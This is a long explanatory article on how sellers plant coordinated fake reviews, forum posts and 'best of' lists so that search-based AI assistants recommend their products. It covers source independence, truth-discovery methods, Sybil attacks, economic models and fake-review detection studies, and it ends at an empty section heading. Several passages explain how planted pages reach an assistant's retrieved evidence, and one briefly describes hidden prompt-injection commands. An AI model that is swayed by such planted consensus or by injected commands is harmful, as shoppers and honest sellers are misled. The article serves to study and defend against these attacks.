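# Can AI assistants that search the web resist fake consensus about products and services?

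## How a search-based assistant forms a product judgment, and what fake consensus is

An AI assistant with web search is a language model that retrieves web pages and writes its answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Baidu's Wenxin which air purifier or face cream to buy, and they often rely on the answer instead of spending an hour reading reviews. Sellers therefore have a reason to write for the assistant. One seller can publish favourable reviews, forum answers and "best of" lists under dozens of names, so that many unconnected people seem to recommend the same product. Fake consensus is this apparent agreement among many sources that trace back to one interested party.

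### From question to recommendation

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant, "Which air purifier should I buy for a small bedroom?" The assistant first decides whether to search the web. If it does not, the answer comes entirely from prior knowledge, which is what the model learned about brands during training. Prior knowledge still affects the answer when the assistant does search. OpenAI's customer help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, lists what ChatGPT uses to choose products: prices, descriptions and other content from third parties, OpenAI's safety and product policies, and responses the model generates before it considers new search results.

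When the assistant does search, it usually rewrites the question first. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries, sometimes sends them to outside search companies, and may send narrower queries after seeing the first results. Google calls its version "query fan-out". In its example, a question about a weedy lawn can lead to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The purifier question might become "best air purifier small bedroom 2026" and "quiet air purifier reviews".

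Sellers can guess these queries. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) mapped a network of accounts that publish paid articles on three Chinese content platforms. About half of the ranked lists posted in 2026 by the network's main accounts on one platform repeated the query keyword in their titles, and about half included the year.

A search engine then ranks the matching pages, and the system gives the model a handful of the top ones. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) uses ten pages in its tests and writes this step as $E = S(q; W)$, where $E$ is the evidence that the search engine $S$ returns from the web $W$ for the question $q$. The model writes its recommendation from $E$ and $q$. A seller who plants pages changes only $W$, which becomes the slightly larger web $W \cup W_{fake}$. The seller only has to publish pages that rank high enough to reach the model, and needs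 no access to the model, the search index or the shopper's question.

Finally, the model names a few purifiers, gives reasons and attaches links. The links are an imperfect record of which pages influenced the recommendation. According to Martinez's survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), an assistant can cite a page without using it, or paraphrase a page without linking to it. The sources also change when the same question is repeated. In measurements that Martinez reports, covering four systems over 45 days, the sources behind repeated answers had a Jaccard overlap (shared sources divided by all sources in either answer) of only about 0.34 to 0.42, and the overlap was only slightly higher for repeats within a single day. One screenshot of an assistant recommending a planted product, or refusing to, is therefore weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

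### Where planted content gets in

Luo and Chen sort web pages by who may write them. Editorial pages belong to licensed media and to brands' own sites. Commercial pages are marketplace listings and retailer catalogues, which only sellers can fill in. User-generated content is text that any account holder can post without editorial approval, on forums, question sites, blog platforms and self-publishing portals. It is the cheapest of these to plant, because a search engine retrieves the page on the reputation of the site that hosts it while anybody at all can write the text. (It is also prominent: in their Chinese-language sample, such pages held the top search position for more than half of the queries.)

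For the purifier, the planted material might be a batch of marketplace reviews. OpenAI's shopping help page says that the model generates review summaries from public websites and that OpenAI does not verify the reviews. The planted material might also be a forum thread. *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?*, an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, describes a brand that posts a question on Reddit or Quora and then uses a second account to recommend its own product at length. It also describes a "top 10" blog post secretly written by one of the brands on the list. Seller pages are the least deceptive entry point because readers can see whose pages they are, but other lists can still copy a false specification from them.

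The assistant's operator controls when the assistant searches, how it rewrites the question, which retrieved pages reach the model, how the model is trained and instructed, and what the answer tells the shopper about its sources. The operator does not control who opens accounts on outside forums or how hard a marketplace works to delete fake reviews. If it relies on an outside search company, it does not fully control the ranking of results either.

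Some operators control more than the assistant itself. Google retrieves from its own index with its own ranking systems. Baidu runs both the Wenxin assistant and Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform that supplies many of Wenxin's citations. Baidu could therefore, in principle, inspect the accounts behind those articles and close them.

Operators say they filter their sources. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a model trained to read trusted sites and avoid low-quality or spammy ones. Google tells site owners in its guide that chasing inauthentic mentions is less useful than it looks, because its AI features depend on ranking systems that favour quality and on other systems that block spam. These are the companies' own accounts, and Tang and colleagues found that Google's AI features cited pages traceable to the paid network.

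IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* reports OpenAI's view that user experiences on sites like Reddit may deserve more trust than paid marketing or the reviews on a product page. That is sensible as long as ordinary users wrote the posts, but it also gives sellers a reason to post on those sites while posing as ordinary users.

### Fake reviews, astroturfing and optimization

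A fake review is one that does not report the honest experience of a real customer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has a rule against fake reviews, and its *Warning Letter* (2025) reproduces the text. The rule forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer's experience of it was. The legal definition of a consumer review covers only evaluations on sites or platforms that exist, at least in part, to collect them. Much of what an assistant retrieves falls outside that definition, but other parts of the rule apply more widely. One provision bars a business from presenting a review site it controls as independent, and the letter mentions an earlier case against trampoline sellers who ran such sites.

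Astroturfing, the wider practice, is coordinated promotion or attack that looks like the independent opinion of ordinary people. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on "grassroots". Fake consensus is the apparent agreement that a reader or an assistant finds after a successful astroturfing campaign. Every sentence in it can be true. A seller could commission thirty accurate articles about a decent purifier, and readers would be deceived only in believing that thirty people had reached the same view separately, so checking the facts in each article would not reveal the deception.

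Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means writing or changing web content so that assistants cite or recommend it. The term dates from a 2023 paper that presented the practice as benign. Luo and Chen use it only for commercial operators who inject fake content, which leaves them without a term for honest optimization. Martinez keeps the broad sense and distinguishes optimization from manipulation by four criteria: whether the content is true, whether a rewrite preserves the original meaning, whether the author discloses who is behind the content, and whether the content hides instructions to the model. A purifier maker who puts measured noise levels in a clear table on its own site is doing an acceptable form of GEO.

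### What fake consensus is not

A single false page, such as a glowing blog post, can do plenty of harm by itself, but a shopper or an assistant can check it against a second opinion. With fake consensus, this check backfires because the seller wrote the second opinion too.

Fake consensus also differs from prompt injection, in which some attackers hide text on a page that directly orders the model to mention only one brand. A filter can look for such text because it contains a command where none belongs. The attacker in Luo and Chen's tests publishes pages that contain no instructions and read like any other user's post, so a model that ignores every hidden command could still believe the reviews.

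Honest marketing is the hardest of these to distinguish from fake consensus, because it also produces many favourable pages with one company's interest behind them. The FTC rule allows honest marketing such as asking all purchasers to post reviews about their experiences.

The CUHK article takes a more permissive view. It reports a game-theoretic study by the marketing scholar Chenxi Liao and colleagues, which distinguishes content written to influence AI systems from fake reviews. In their model, such content can help shoppers by bringing good products with few organic reviews to their attention, but it does damage when the firms behind it sell very poor products. The argument has some force, since a new product with no reviews needs some way to get noticed. But it assumes that shoppers use the assistant to discover products and then check the quality elsewhere, and a shopper who buys based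 on the assistant's answer skips that check. The forum answer posted from a second account also still fails Martinez's disclosure criterion, even if the purifier is good.

In an intermediate case, the maker sends free purifiers to 200 customers and asks them to write what they think. FTC staff advise that the rule allows incentives for reviews as long as the business does not require a particular sentiment, even by implication. For example, "Tell us how much you loved your visit" implies a positive review. Hiding the incentive may still break the law. In separate guidance on endorsements, the FTC advises a video reviewer who receives free knives to disclose the gifts, even if the reviewer has no duty to review them and feels that they do not affect the verdict. Viewers might weigh the review differently if they knew about the gifts.

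These 200 reviews are real and have some value as evidence. How much depends on source independence, which is the degree to which two sources would have said different things if the facts had been different, with neither copying the other or being paid by the same party. The reviewers share a sponsor, which counts against them. But each one has a purifier running in the bedroom, and if it rattled at night, some of them would say so, whereas a hired network would publish the same articles either way.

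An assistant that summarizes the reviews as "owners praise how quiet it is" and drops the disclosures could make honestly disclosed marketing look like independent agreement, with no dishonesty on the seller's part. FTC staff describe a similar problem with star ratings. They say reviews by company insiders can mislead even when every one carries a clear disclosure, if they raise the average rating, because a shopper may look only at the stars.

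### Signals, and how to read an accuracy figure

Researchers who study review fraud look for signals in the text of reviews, in what accounts do and when, and in links between accounts. Text signals include stock phrases and descriptions of the wrong product. Behavioural signals include reviews posted too soon after purchase for anyone to have used the product. Network signals include several accounts posting about the same obscure brand on the same day under copied titles.

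Whatever signal it uses, a detector misses some fake reviews and flags some honest ones, and studies report these mistakes with a few standard measures. If 500 of 10,000 purifier reviews are fake, the base rate (the share of all reviews that are fake) is 5%. A detector that flags 450 of those fakes has a recall (the share of fakes that it flags) of 90%. If it also flags 950 of the 9,500 honest reviews, its false-positive rate is 10%. Even with these rates, most of the reviews it flags are honest. Only 450 of the 1,400 are fake, so its precision (the share of flagged reviews that are fake) is 32%.

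With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$, precision is $rb / (rb + f(1-b))$. The same detector's precision rises to 90% when half the reviews are fake. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate in the sample that produced it.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang and colleagues tested their rule for spotting network accounts against 72 accounts that an annotator had labelled by hand, and they report precision and recall of 92.3% each. Those percentages and the published confidence interval are consistent with 60 correct flags, 5 wrong flags, 5 misses and 2 accounts rightly left alone. If those counts are right, about 90% of the sample belonged to the network, so a rule that flagged every account would also have had about 90% precision. The result supports using the rule to map a network from inside, but it gives almost no idea how many innocent accounts the rule would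 flag on an ordinary forum.

### What it would mean to resist

The obvious test is whether the assistant avoids recommending the planted product. Luo and Chen measure this with a fooled rate, the share of test cases in which the planted brand appears in the answer. They use invented brands, which makes scoring easy because there is no good reason to recommend a product that does not exist. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a harder case, in which pages controlled by the seller make a flawed product look better supported than it is. A planted campaign for a product that deserves its praise is harder still. Some of the brands that pay the network in *GEOHunter* also attract genuine coverage, so an assistant that names one of them may be giving the right answer based partly on planted evidence.

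An assistant can also get a low fooled rate by naming only the most famous brands, since it will then never fall for an unknown one. But it will also miss the excellent purifier from a small new maker, which hurts honest sellers and shoppers. So the assistant also has to keep recommending good products that it did not know from training, and a study that reports only the fooled rate doesn't show whether it does.

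The remaining test is what the assistant tells the shopper when the evidence is weak. It can say that most of the praise comes from pages with near-identical wording, or that it found no independent measurements, rather than endorsing the product or silently dropping it. Assistants occasionally do this. When Tang and colleagues asked about road bikes, Google AI Overviews attributed one brand's "king" title to commercial promotion, while Baidu's Wenxin repeated the title as fact in two of three runs. A warning on every answer wouldn't help shoppers distinguish weak evidence from strong, so the assistant has to warn them only when the sources are thin or connected.

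## Theory: when agreement among sources counts as evidence

Suppose honest reviewers praise a good air purifier with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. A favourable review is then 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the purifier is good as if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a reader who sees the review should multiply the odds that the purifier is good by the same factor, so even odds become a 70% probability.

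If five people tried the purifier separately and all praised it, each review multiplies the odds by 7/3, and all five together multiply them by $(7/3)^5$, or about 69. That raises a probability of 50% to almost 99%. But if four of them copied the first, the chance of seeing five favourable reviews is the chance that the first was favourable, so all five together multiply the odds by only 7/3. An assistant that treats the copies as separate opinions overstates the evidence about thirtyfold.

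### Why more unanimity can weaken the case

Readers rarely know which of these situations they are in. Suppose there is a 10% chance, whatever the purifier's quality, that someone has run a campaign that makes every review favourable. Unanimous praise can then come from a campaign or from honest reviewers who happen to agree, and $n$ unanimous reviews multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9(0.7^n)}{0.1 + 0.9(0.3^n)}$$

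The multiplier peaks at about 3.3 with three reviews. It falls to 2.5 with five and to 1.25 with ten, so ten glowing reviews are weaker evidence than one.

This happens because honest people disagree. Ten honest reviewers would all praise even a good purifier only about 3% of the time, so ten favourable reviews out of ten are much more likely if there is a campaign. If a reader starts with even odds that the purifier is good, the probability of a campaign rises from 10% to 57% after five favourable reviews and to 89% after ten. Campaigns are equally common for good and bad purifiers in this example, so a reader who is nearly sure of a campaign has learned almost nothing about the purifier's quality.

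In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out the same effect for laboratory tests and police line-ups. In one example, a test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy is wrong 30% of the time, and 1% of pots contain a contaminant that makes the test come out "British" nine times in ten, wherever the pot was made. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five positive results in a row and then falls back towards 50%. In the line-up example, a 1% chance of a biased line-up keeps the probability of guilt below 95%, no matter how many witnesses unanimously pick the same suspect.

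In a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that the paper has no data from real line-ups and probably depends heavily on an assumption of independence. The purifier numbers are also invented, so it's worth changing them to see which conclusions still hold.

### Changing the assumptions

The steep fall depends on honest reviewers disagreeing fairly often. If 98% of them praise a good purifier, ten out of ten favourable reviews is roughly what a good purifier should get, and those reviews multiply the odds by 8.4 instead of 1.25. Unanimous reviews should therefore be less suspicious for a phone cable, which either works or doesn't, than for a perfume.

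Bad products may also be more likely to have campaigns. The last column of the table assumes that 15% of bad purifiers and 5% of good ones have one.

| Unanimous favourable reviews | Independent reviewers | 10% chance of a campaign | Campaigns for 5% of good and 15% of bad products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 13 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 69 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4,800 | 1.25 | 0.51 |

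In that column, unanimous praise counts against the purifier from the seventh review on, and the multiplier approaches 5/15, or one third. If the makers of good purifiers ran three times as many campaigns as the makers of bad ones, the multiplier would approach three. With enough reviews, whether unanimous praise counts for or against a purifier depends only on which group of makers runs more campaigns.

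Mixed reviews look far more convincing because, in the basic example, a single bad review rules out a campaign. Eight good reviews and two bad ones therefore multiply the odds by $(7/3)^6$, about 161. That figure depends on campaigns never producing a bad review. If each review under a campaign is favourable with probability 0.9, perhaps because a few real customers still get through, the multiplier drops to about 11. A seller who knows that readers trust mixed reviews can also add a couple of mild complaints, for example about the length of the power cord. If every campaign imitates the mix of reviews that a good purifier would earn, no number of such reviews can multiply the odds by more than 10, which is 1 divided by the 10% chance of a campaign.

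Many connected sources, such as the 200 customers who received free purifiers, are neither copies nor strangers. For measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance, $k$ sources are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite this formula from earlier work on combining expert judgements. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 200 customers are worth about 18 independent ones, and no number of extra customers could bring the total above 20. With a correlation of 0.5 the ceiling is 2. Star ratings are not normally distributed measurements, so this is only a rough guide.

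The usual advice to count each source once can also undercount the evidence. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for an artificial case in which each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the correlation between their being right is 0.3, and 1 only if they are perfect copies. An assistant that treats all 200 customers as one source therefore discards evidence.

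### Finding copies by their shared mistakes

All of these calculations require some idea of which sources depend on which, and copiers seldom admit it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, looked for dependence as part of truth discovery, which means deciding which of several conflicting claims is right when nobody has labelled the reliable sources. Their method treats shared errors as stronger evidence of copying than shared correct claims, much as a teacher would when checking a multiple-choice exam, because students who have studied can give the same right answers without copying.

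Suppose two independent sources are each wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and each question has $n$ possible wrong answers. They both give the right answer with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ and the same wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon^2/n$. If one of them instead copies each answer from the other with probability $c$, these become

$$c(1-\varepsilon) + (1-c)(1-\varepsilon)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad c\varepsilon + (1-c)\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

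With the settings Dong and colleagues used for their test on real data ($\varepsilon = 0.2$, $n = 100$, $c = 0.8$), each shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

The algorithm then weights each source's vote by the chance that it reached its answer independently. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, they get 1, 0.68 and 0.46 votes, for a total of 2.14. Finding copiers requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing who copied, so the algorithm alternates between the two problems until its answers stop changing.

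The real data were 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. On 100 books whose covers gave the correct authors, simple voting got 71 right. Giving copiers less weight raised this to 83. The full method also gave accurate stores more weight and treated similar author lists as partial agreement, which raised it to 89.

A list of authors is right or wrong, but "pleasantly quiet" is a matter of taste. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of two people who rate all the *Star Wars* films alike, perhaps because both like science fiction. Owners of a good purifier will also agree innocently, and there are no wrong answers to distinguish them from paid reviewers.

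Product pages contain some checkable claims. If eight "best of" lists give the same invented noise measurement, that is strong evidence that the figure has a common origin. It isn't evidence that a seller paid for the lists, since eight bloggers may have copied one specification sheet. If a seller commissions thirty accurate articles, there are no shared errors to reveal their common origin.

Rewriting makes copies harder to spot by their wording, so it is more useful to check where the evidence came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading prompt that requires the evaluator to trace each source to its "evidence root". Two sites that paraphrase one press release share a root, while two laboratories that each measured the purifier would have separate roots, even if they reached the same result.

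Careful liars can also beat the copy detector. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of sources pushing the same false value against 25 ordinary sources. When the group's members copied everything from a single leader, even 1,000 of them could not get one false value accepted. But four were enough when the leader was right about everything else and the followers copied only 80% of its other answers, picking the rest at random. Getting five false values accepted this way took more than 700 sources, but a purifier seller may need only one false value accepted. A review site can list every fan speed and filter size correctly and lie only about which purifier is best.

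A search for shared errors can also fail when most of the sources are connected. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, studied this problem with 13 question-answering agents built on five language models. If related agents form a majority, their shared answer becomes the method's best guess at the truth, so the agents appear to share no mistakes and keep their full votes. The search could fail in the same way if most of the pages that an assistant retrieves about purifiers come from one campaign.

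Berti-Equille avoids this circularity by grouping agents by which model they run on, or by how often they agree overall, so that each group gets about one vote. On 160 exam questions, this method was 72% accurate, compared with 62% for majority voting. Across 2,852 combinations of agents, however, it helped when the largest group was weaker than the rest and hurt when that group was the strongest, and Berti-Equille found no statistic that could identify which case applied without some known answers. For purifier reviews, grouping by agreement would also give honest owners less weight because they like the same product. Grouping by provenance avoids this, if the assistant can find out who is behind each page.

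### Counting voices where identities are cheap

Establishing that sources are independent is hard on the open web, where one seller can have many names. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed this problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or run calculations for strangers. Such a network protects itself from a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines. This protection fails in a Sybil attack, in which one party uses different names to pose as many.

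Douceur concludes that without a trusted central authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. A participant can set each newcomer a test that uses up some resource, such as a computing puzzle, but an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 50 newcomers. If the newcomers don't all take the test at once, the attacker can reuse the same resources for an unlimited number of fake identities. The participant can also let existing members vouch for new ones, but if three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit any number of others.

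Opening a forum account may take an email address and a phone number, which hardly limits a company with a marketing budget. Forums also don't make all their members prove at the same moment that they are separate people. Upvotes are a form of vouching, and fake accounts can upvote each other. A seller can likewise get a claim past a filter that counts how many pages repeat it by publishing enough pages.

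Douceur's argument does not rule out defenses that rely on a central authority. A marketplace that accepts reviews only from paying customers acts as one, so each extra identity costs at least the price of an order. A good track record is a weaker safeguard. Yu and colleagues (2008) point out in *SybilGuard* that fake identities can behave well at first and attack later, like the liars who were accurate about everything else.

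### When fake praise misleads, and when it only wastes money

Even cheap identities cost something, so the amount of fake praise depends on what a seller can gain from it. Mayzlin's *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (2006) models two firms that know which of their products is better, a shopper who doesn't, and some early buyers who post truthfully. Both firms can post anonymous praise for their own product, and each extra post may cost more than the last. The shopper reads one post at random, knowing it may be fake.

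The firm with the worse product posts more fakes, because honest buyers already praise the better product. Yet praise remains persuasive. In one solution of Mayzlin's equations, the better product gets three honest posts and one fake, and the worse product gets two fakes. A shopper who follows a random post then chooses correctly two times out of three. Without the fakes, the shopper would always choose correctly.

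This depends on posting being costly and on honest posts existing. If posting costs fall to one hundredth in the same example, the equations give about 41 fakes alongside the three honest posts, and the shopper is right only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Mayzlin also shows that praise stops being persuasive as honest posts disappear. A purifier that launched last week is close to that case because it has hardly any real owners yet.

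Other models give more optimistic results. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, finds that manipulation makes a forum more informative if better firms do more of it, and less informative if worse firms do. Better firms manipulate more when they gain more from additional manipulation, net of costs, than worse firms do. In the purifier table, the corresponding question is whether good or bad products have more campaigns, which theory alone doesn't settle.

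Dellarocas finds that when honest opinions are precise enough, every firm would in many settings be better off if manipulation were impossible. Firms still pay for it because shoppers expect some inflation and discount all praise, even for a firm that planted none. In this "rat race", firms mostly waste money on fake praise. Filters that make manipulation more expensive reduce the waste, and as the number of honest posts grows, firms benefit more from such filters than shoppers do.

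All of these results assume that readers know how much faking to expect. Yasui and Yoshimoto (2025), in *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews*, compare such readers with naive ones who take ratings at face value. When readers are informed, fake reviews don't change expected prices or sales, and readers gain a little because the fakes carry some information about quality. Naive readers are worse off because they buy too much of the overrated products, and stronger competition between sellers can increase this harm by increasing the number of fakes.

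If an assistant takes every page at face value, planted praise can mislead it, and a shopper who sees only its summary has little chance to correct the mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) cites experiments in which repetition alone changed which claims language models treated as true. Discounting all praise by a fixed amount wouldn't solve the problem, because a small purifier maker that planted nothing would lose as much credit as a seller with thirty fake reviewers.

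## Labelled-text studies: recognising a fake review from its words

To test a fake-review detector, researchers need a set of reviews in which they already know which are fake. Some early studies counted duplicate reviews as fake, but careful forgers don't reuse text. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid people to write fake reviews.

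### Four hundred reviews at a dollar each

Ott and colleagues posted 400 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous workers do small jobs online. Each worker was asked to imagine working in the marketing department of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels, for a boss who wanted a realistic, favourable review written as if by a guest. The job paid one dollar, and nobody could do it twice. For the honest half, they took five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, dropped those by first-time reviewers because they were more likely to be fake, and chose 400 similar in length to the paid ones.

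Three students then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the best score was significantly better than guessing. All three were too trusting. The best student caught 36% of the fakes, and the most trusting only 19%.

A simple program did far better. It gives every word and pair of words a weight, adds up the weights in a review, and calls the review fake if the total passes a threshold. Ott and colleagues always tested it on reviews of hotels that were not in its training data. Using single words alone, it was 88.4% accurate. Adding word pairs and counts of words in psychological categories, such as emotion, raised this to 89.8%.

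The honest reviews used words like "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location" more often, while the fakes used more words like "luxury", "vacation", "my husband" and "I". This makes sense because a writer who has never seen the hotel can easily invent personal details but will struggle to describe the layout of the room.

The strongest sign of a fake was the word "Chicago". Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, suggest that fake reviewers tend to give a hotel's full name, including the city. They trained a word classifier on an enlarged version of the Chicago collection and tested it on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, where the word "Chicago" doesn't help. Accuracy fell to 74%, and the classifier missed 40% of the fakes. Adding scores for broader habits, such as mentioning hotel and city names, raised accuracy to 78%.

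These reviews are all about hotels. A detector for air purifier reviews can't rely on mentions of bathrooms, so it would need its own training examples.

High scores can also come from accidents in how researchers collected the reviews. In *Semantics of Subterfuge*, Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026) trained newer language models on seven collections of honest and deceptive text. Their best model scored 92.5% on the Chicago reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a set of book reviews, three models scored 100%. But the honest and fake reviews in that set were about different books, so "thriller" appeared only in fakes and "Stephen" only in honest reviews.

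The Chicago collection may have a milder form of this problem. Its fakes come from one-off paid workers, and its honest reviews come from people who had posted on TripAdvisor before. A program could get some of its accuracy from differences between the two groups of writers that have nothing to do with lying.

### The same method on Yelp

Fakes from a real review site would avoid this problem, and Yelp made that test possible by publishing the reviews its secret filter had removed. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, collected 58,517 reviews of Chicago restaurants, of which Yelp had filtered 8,368, and a smaller set of hotel reviews. They treated filtered reviews as fake, so any mistakes the filter made are also mistakes in their labels.

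They got 67.8% accuracy for restaurants and about 65% for hotels when they used Ott's method on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. Their version scored 88.8% on the original paid fakes, so a faulty implementation doesn't explain the lower accuracy. Accuracy was still at most 67.6% when they copied Ott's design more closely by using only four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels.

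They also trained the classifier on the paid fakes and tested it on Yelp reviews of the same 20 hotels. It was right about 53% of the time and caught less than a third of the filtered reviews. In every row of the table, half the test reviews were fake, so guessing would score 50%.

| Study | Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues | Paid fakes, Chicago hotels | Paid fakes, other Chicago hotels | 90% |
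| Qu and colleagues | Paid fakes, Chicago hotels | Paid fakes, hotels in three other cities | 74% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Filtered Yelp reviews, restaurants | Filtered Yelp reviews, restaurants | 68% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Paid fakes, Chicago hotels | Filtered Yelp reviews, same hotels | 53% |

To find out why the paid fakes were so much easier, Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word $w$ occurs in the fake reviews, $F(w)$, and in the honest ones, $N(w)$. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

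$$KL(F\|N) = \sum_w F(w)\log_2\frac{F(w)}{N(w)}$$

A word adds a lot to this sum if it is common in fakes and rare in honest reviews. Swapping $F$ and $N$ picks out the words that honest reviewers prefer. A related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each group's word frequencies with the average of the two. It ranges from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 1 when the groups share no words.

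The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.27 for the paid fakes, but 0.12 for Yelp's hotel reviews and 0.10 for its restaurant reviews. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the paid fakes was about the same in both directions (1.01 and 1.10), because each group used many words that the other seldom did. For Yelp's hotel reviews it was 2.23 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, and 200 words accounted for three quarters of that difference.

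Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that people who write fake Yelp reviews mostly write like everyone else but overuse a few words, such as "us", "price", "feel" and "nice". The Mechanical Turk workers had only a dollar at stake and probably knew little about the hotels, whereas someone faking reviews for a real business has more to gain and knows the place better.

That explanation is plausible, but the published word frequencies are hard to believe. According to them, "us" is 58 times as common in the filtered hotel reviews as in the unfiltered ones. If the word is spread evenly over reviews of about a hundred words, a rule that flagged every review containing "us" would be right about three times in four, more often than the full word classifier. The failure of the classifier trained on paid fakes is better evidence that those fakes were unrepresentative, because it doesn't depend on these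 frequencies.

### What a flag is worth

The 68% accuracy may overstate how useful the classifier is, because half the reviews in the test were fake. On this balanced restaurant data, its precision was 64.5% and its recall 79.3%. At those rates, out of 1,000 fake and 1,000 honest reviews, it would flag 793 fakes and about 437 honest reviews, a false-positive rate of about 44%.

Yelp had filtered 14.3% of the restaurant reviews. Among 1,000 reviews with fakes at that rate, the classifier would flag 113 of the 143 fakes and 374 of the 857 honest reviews, so only about 23% of flagged reviews would be fake.

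A flag multiplies the odds that a review is fake by about 1.8 (the recall divided by the false-positive rate). That's weaker evidence than one honest review in the earlier purifier example, which multiplied the odds that the purifier was good by 2.3. Even if Ott's classifier somehow kept its 90% accuracy on Yelp, only about 60 of every 100 reviews it flagged would be fake.

If an assistant dropped every review that the Yelp classifier flagged, the share of fakes in what it read would fall from 14% to about 6%. But it would also lose 44% of the honest reviews, and for a purifier with only a dozen reviews, that could be most of the useful information.

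### Reviews written by language models

People wrote the fake reviews in these studies, and Ott and colleagues needed about two weeks to collect 400 of them. A language model can write that many in minutes. In *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*, a trained classifier almost perfectly recognised reviews written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but human raters did much worse.

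Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, made the task harder. They studied 1,000 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged 30 words and often contained misspellings. They then instructed ChatGPT o1 to imitate these features, and showed 25 of its reviews and 25 real ones to 288 adults in the UK.

The participants were right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. Like Ott's students, they tended to judge reviews real, accepting 66% of the real ones but also 64% of the fakes. People who said they were more familiar with language models did no better.

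Experience does seem to help with other kinds of text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who used language models daily for writing were very good at spotting AI-written non-fiction. It also cites experiments in which most readers scored 50–52%, and training raised accuracy only to about 55%. A typical Amazon review is so short that it gives even an experienced reader little evidence.

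Meng and colleagues then gave the same 50 reviews to seven language models and asked them whether each was real or fake. The models were right between 36% and 50% of the time, and on average they caught 9% of the fakes. ChatGPT o1 caught about 1% of the fakes it had written, and Grok-3 labelled every review real. Except for Grok-3, the models tended to do worse on longer fakes, while people were more suspicious of reviews with high ratings. If an assistant has the same weakness as the models, a seller may be able to get a fake past it by adding detail.

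The test was small, with 25 fakes from one model, and the instructions were designed to make them convincing. Meng and colleagues tested general-purpose chatbots without giving them examples to learn from, and did not test any programs trained to detect AI text. Their paper's subtitle nevertheless calls fake reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines".

Chatbots were also too trusting when people had written the fakes. Qu and colleagues asked four general-purpose models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge the Chicago hotel reviews. The models caught only 19–48% of the fakes, but when they called a review fake, they were right 68–86% of the time. Their accuracy was 55–67% on a balanced set of 1,600 reviews, where guessing would get about 50%. Qu and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing the results as no better than guessing, a judgment they based on an average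 F1 below 0.5. The models had picked up some real signs of deception, but their threshold for calling a review fake was too high.

Some kinds of help in the prompt made the models less likely to accept reviews as genuine. When Qu and colleagues supplied a list of common features of honest and fake reviews, the models caught 28–58% of the fakes. Samaradiwakara and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on the same hotel reviews from 60% to 72% by showing it four similar, labelled examples. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the score, with or without examples.

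These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and a stronger model might recognise more fakes. But sellers can also use stronger models to write them, and an assistant rarely has a labelled set of purifier reviews to learn from.

### Programs built to detect AI text

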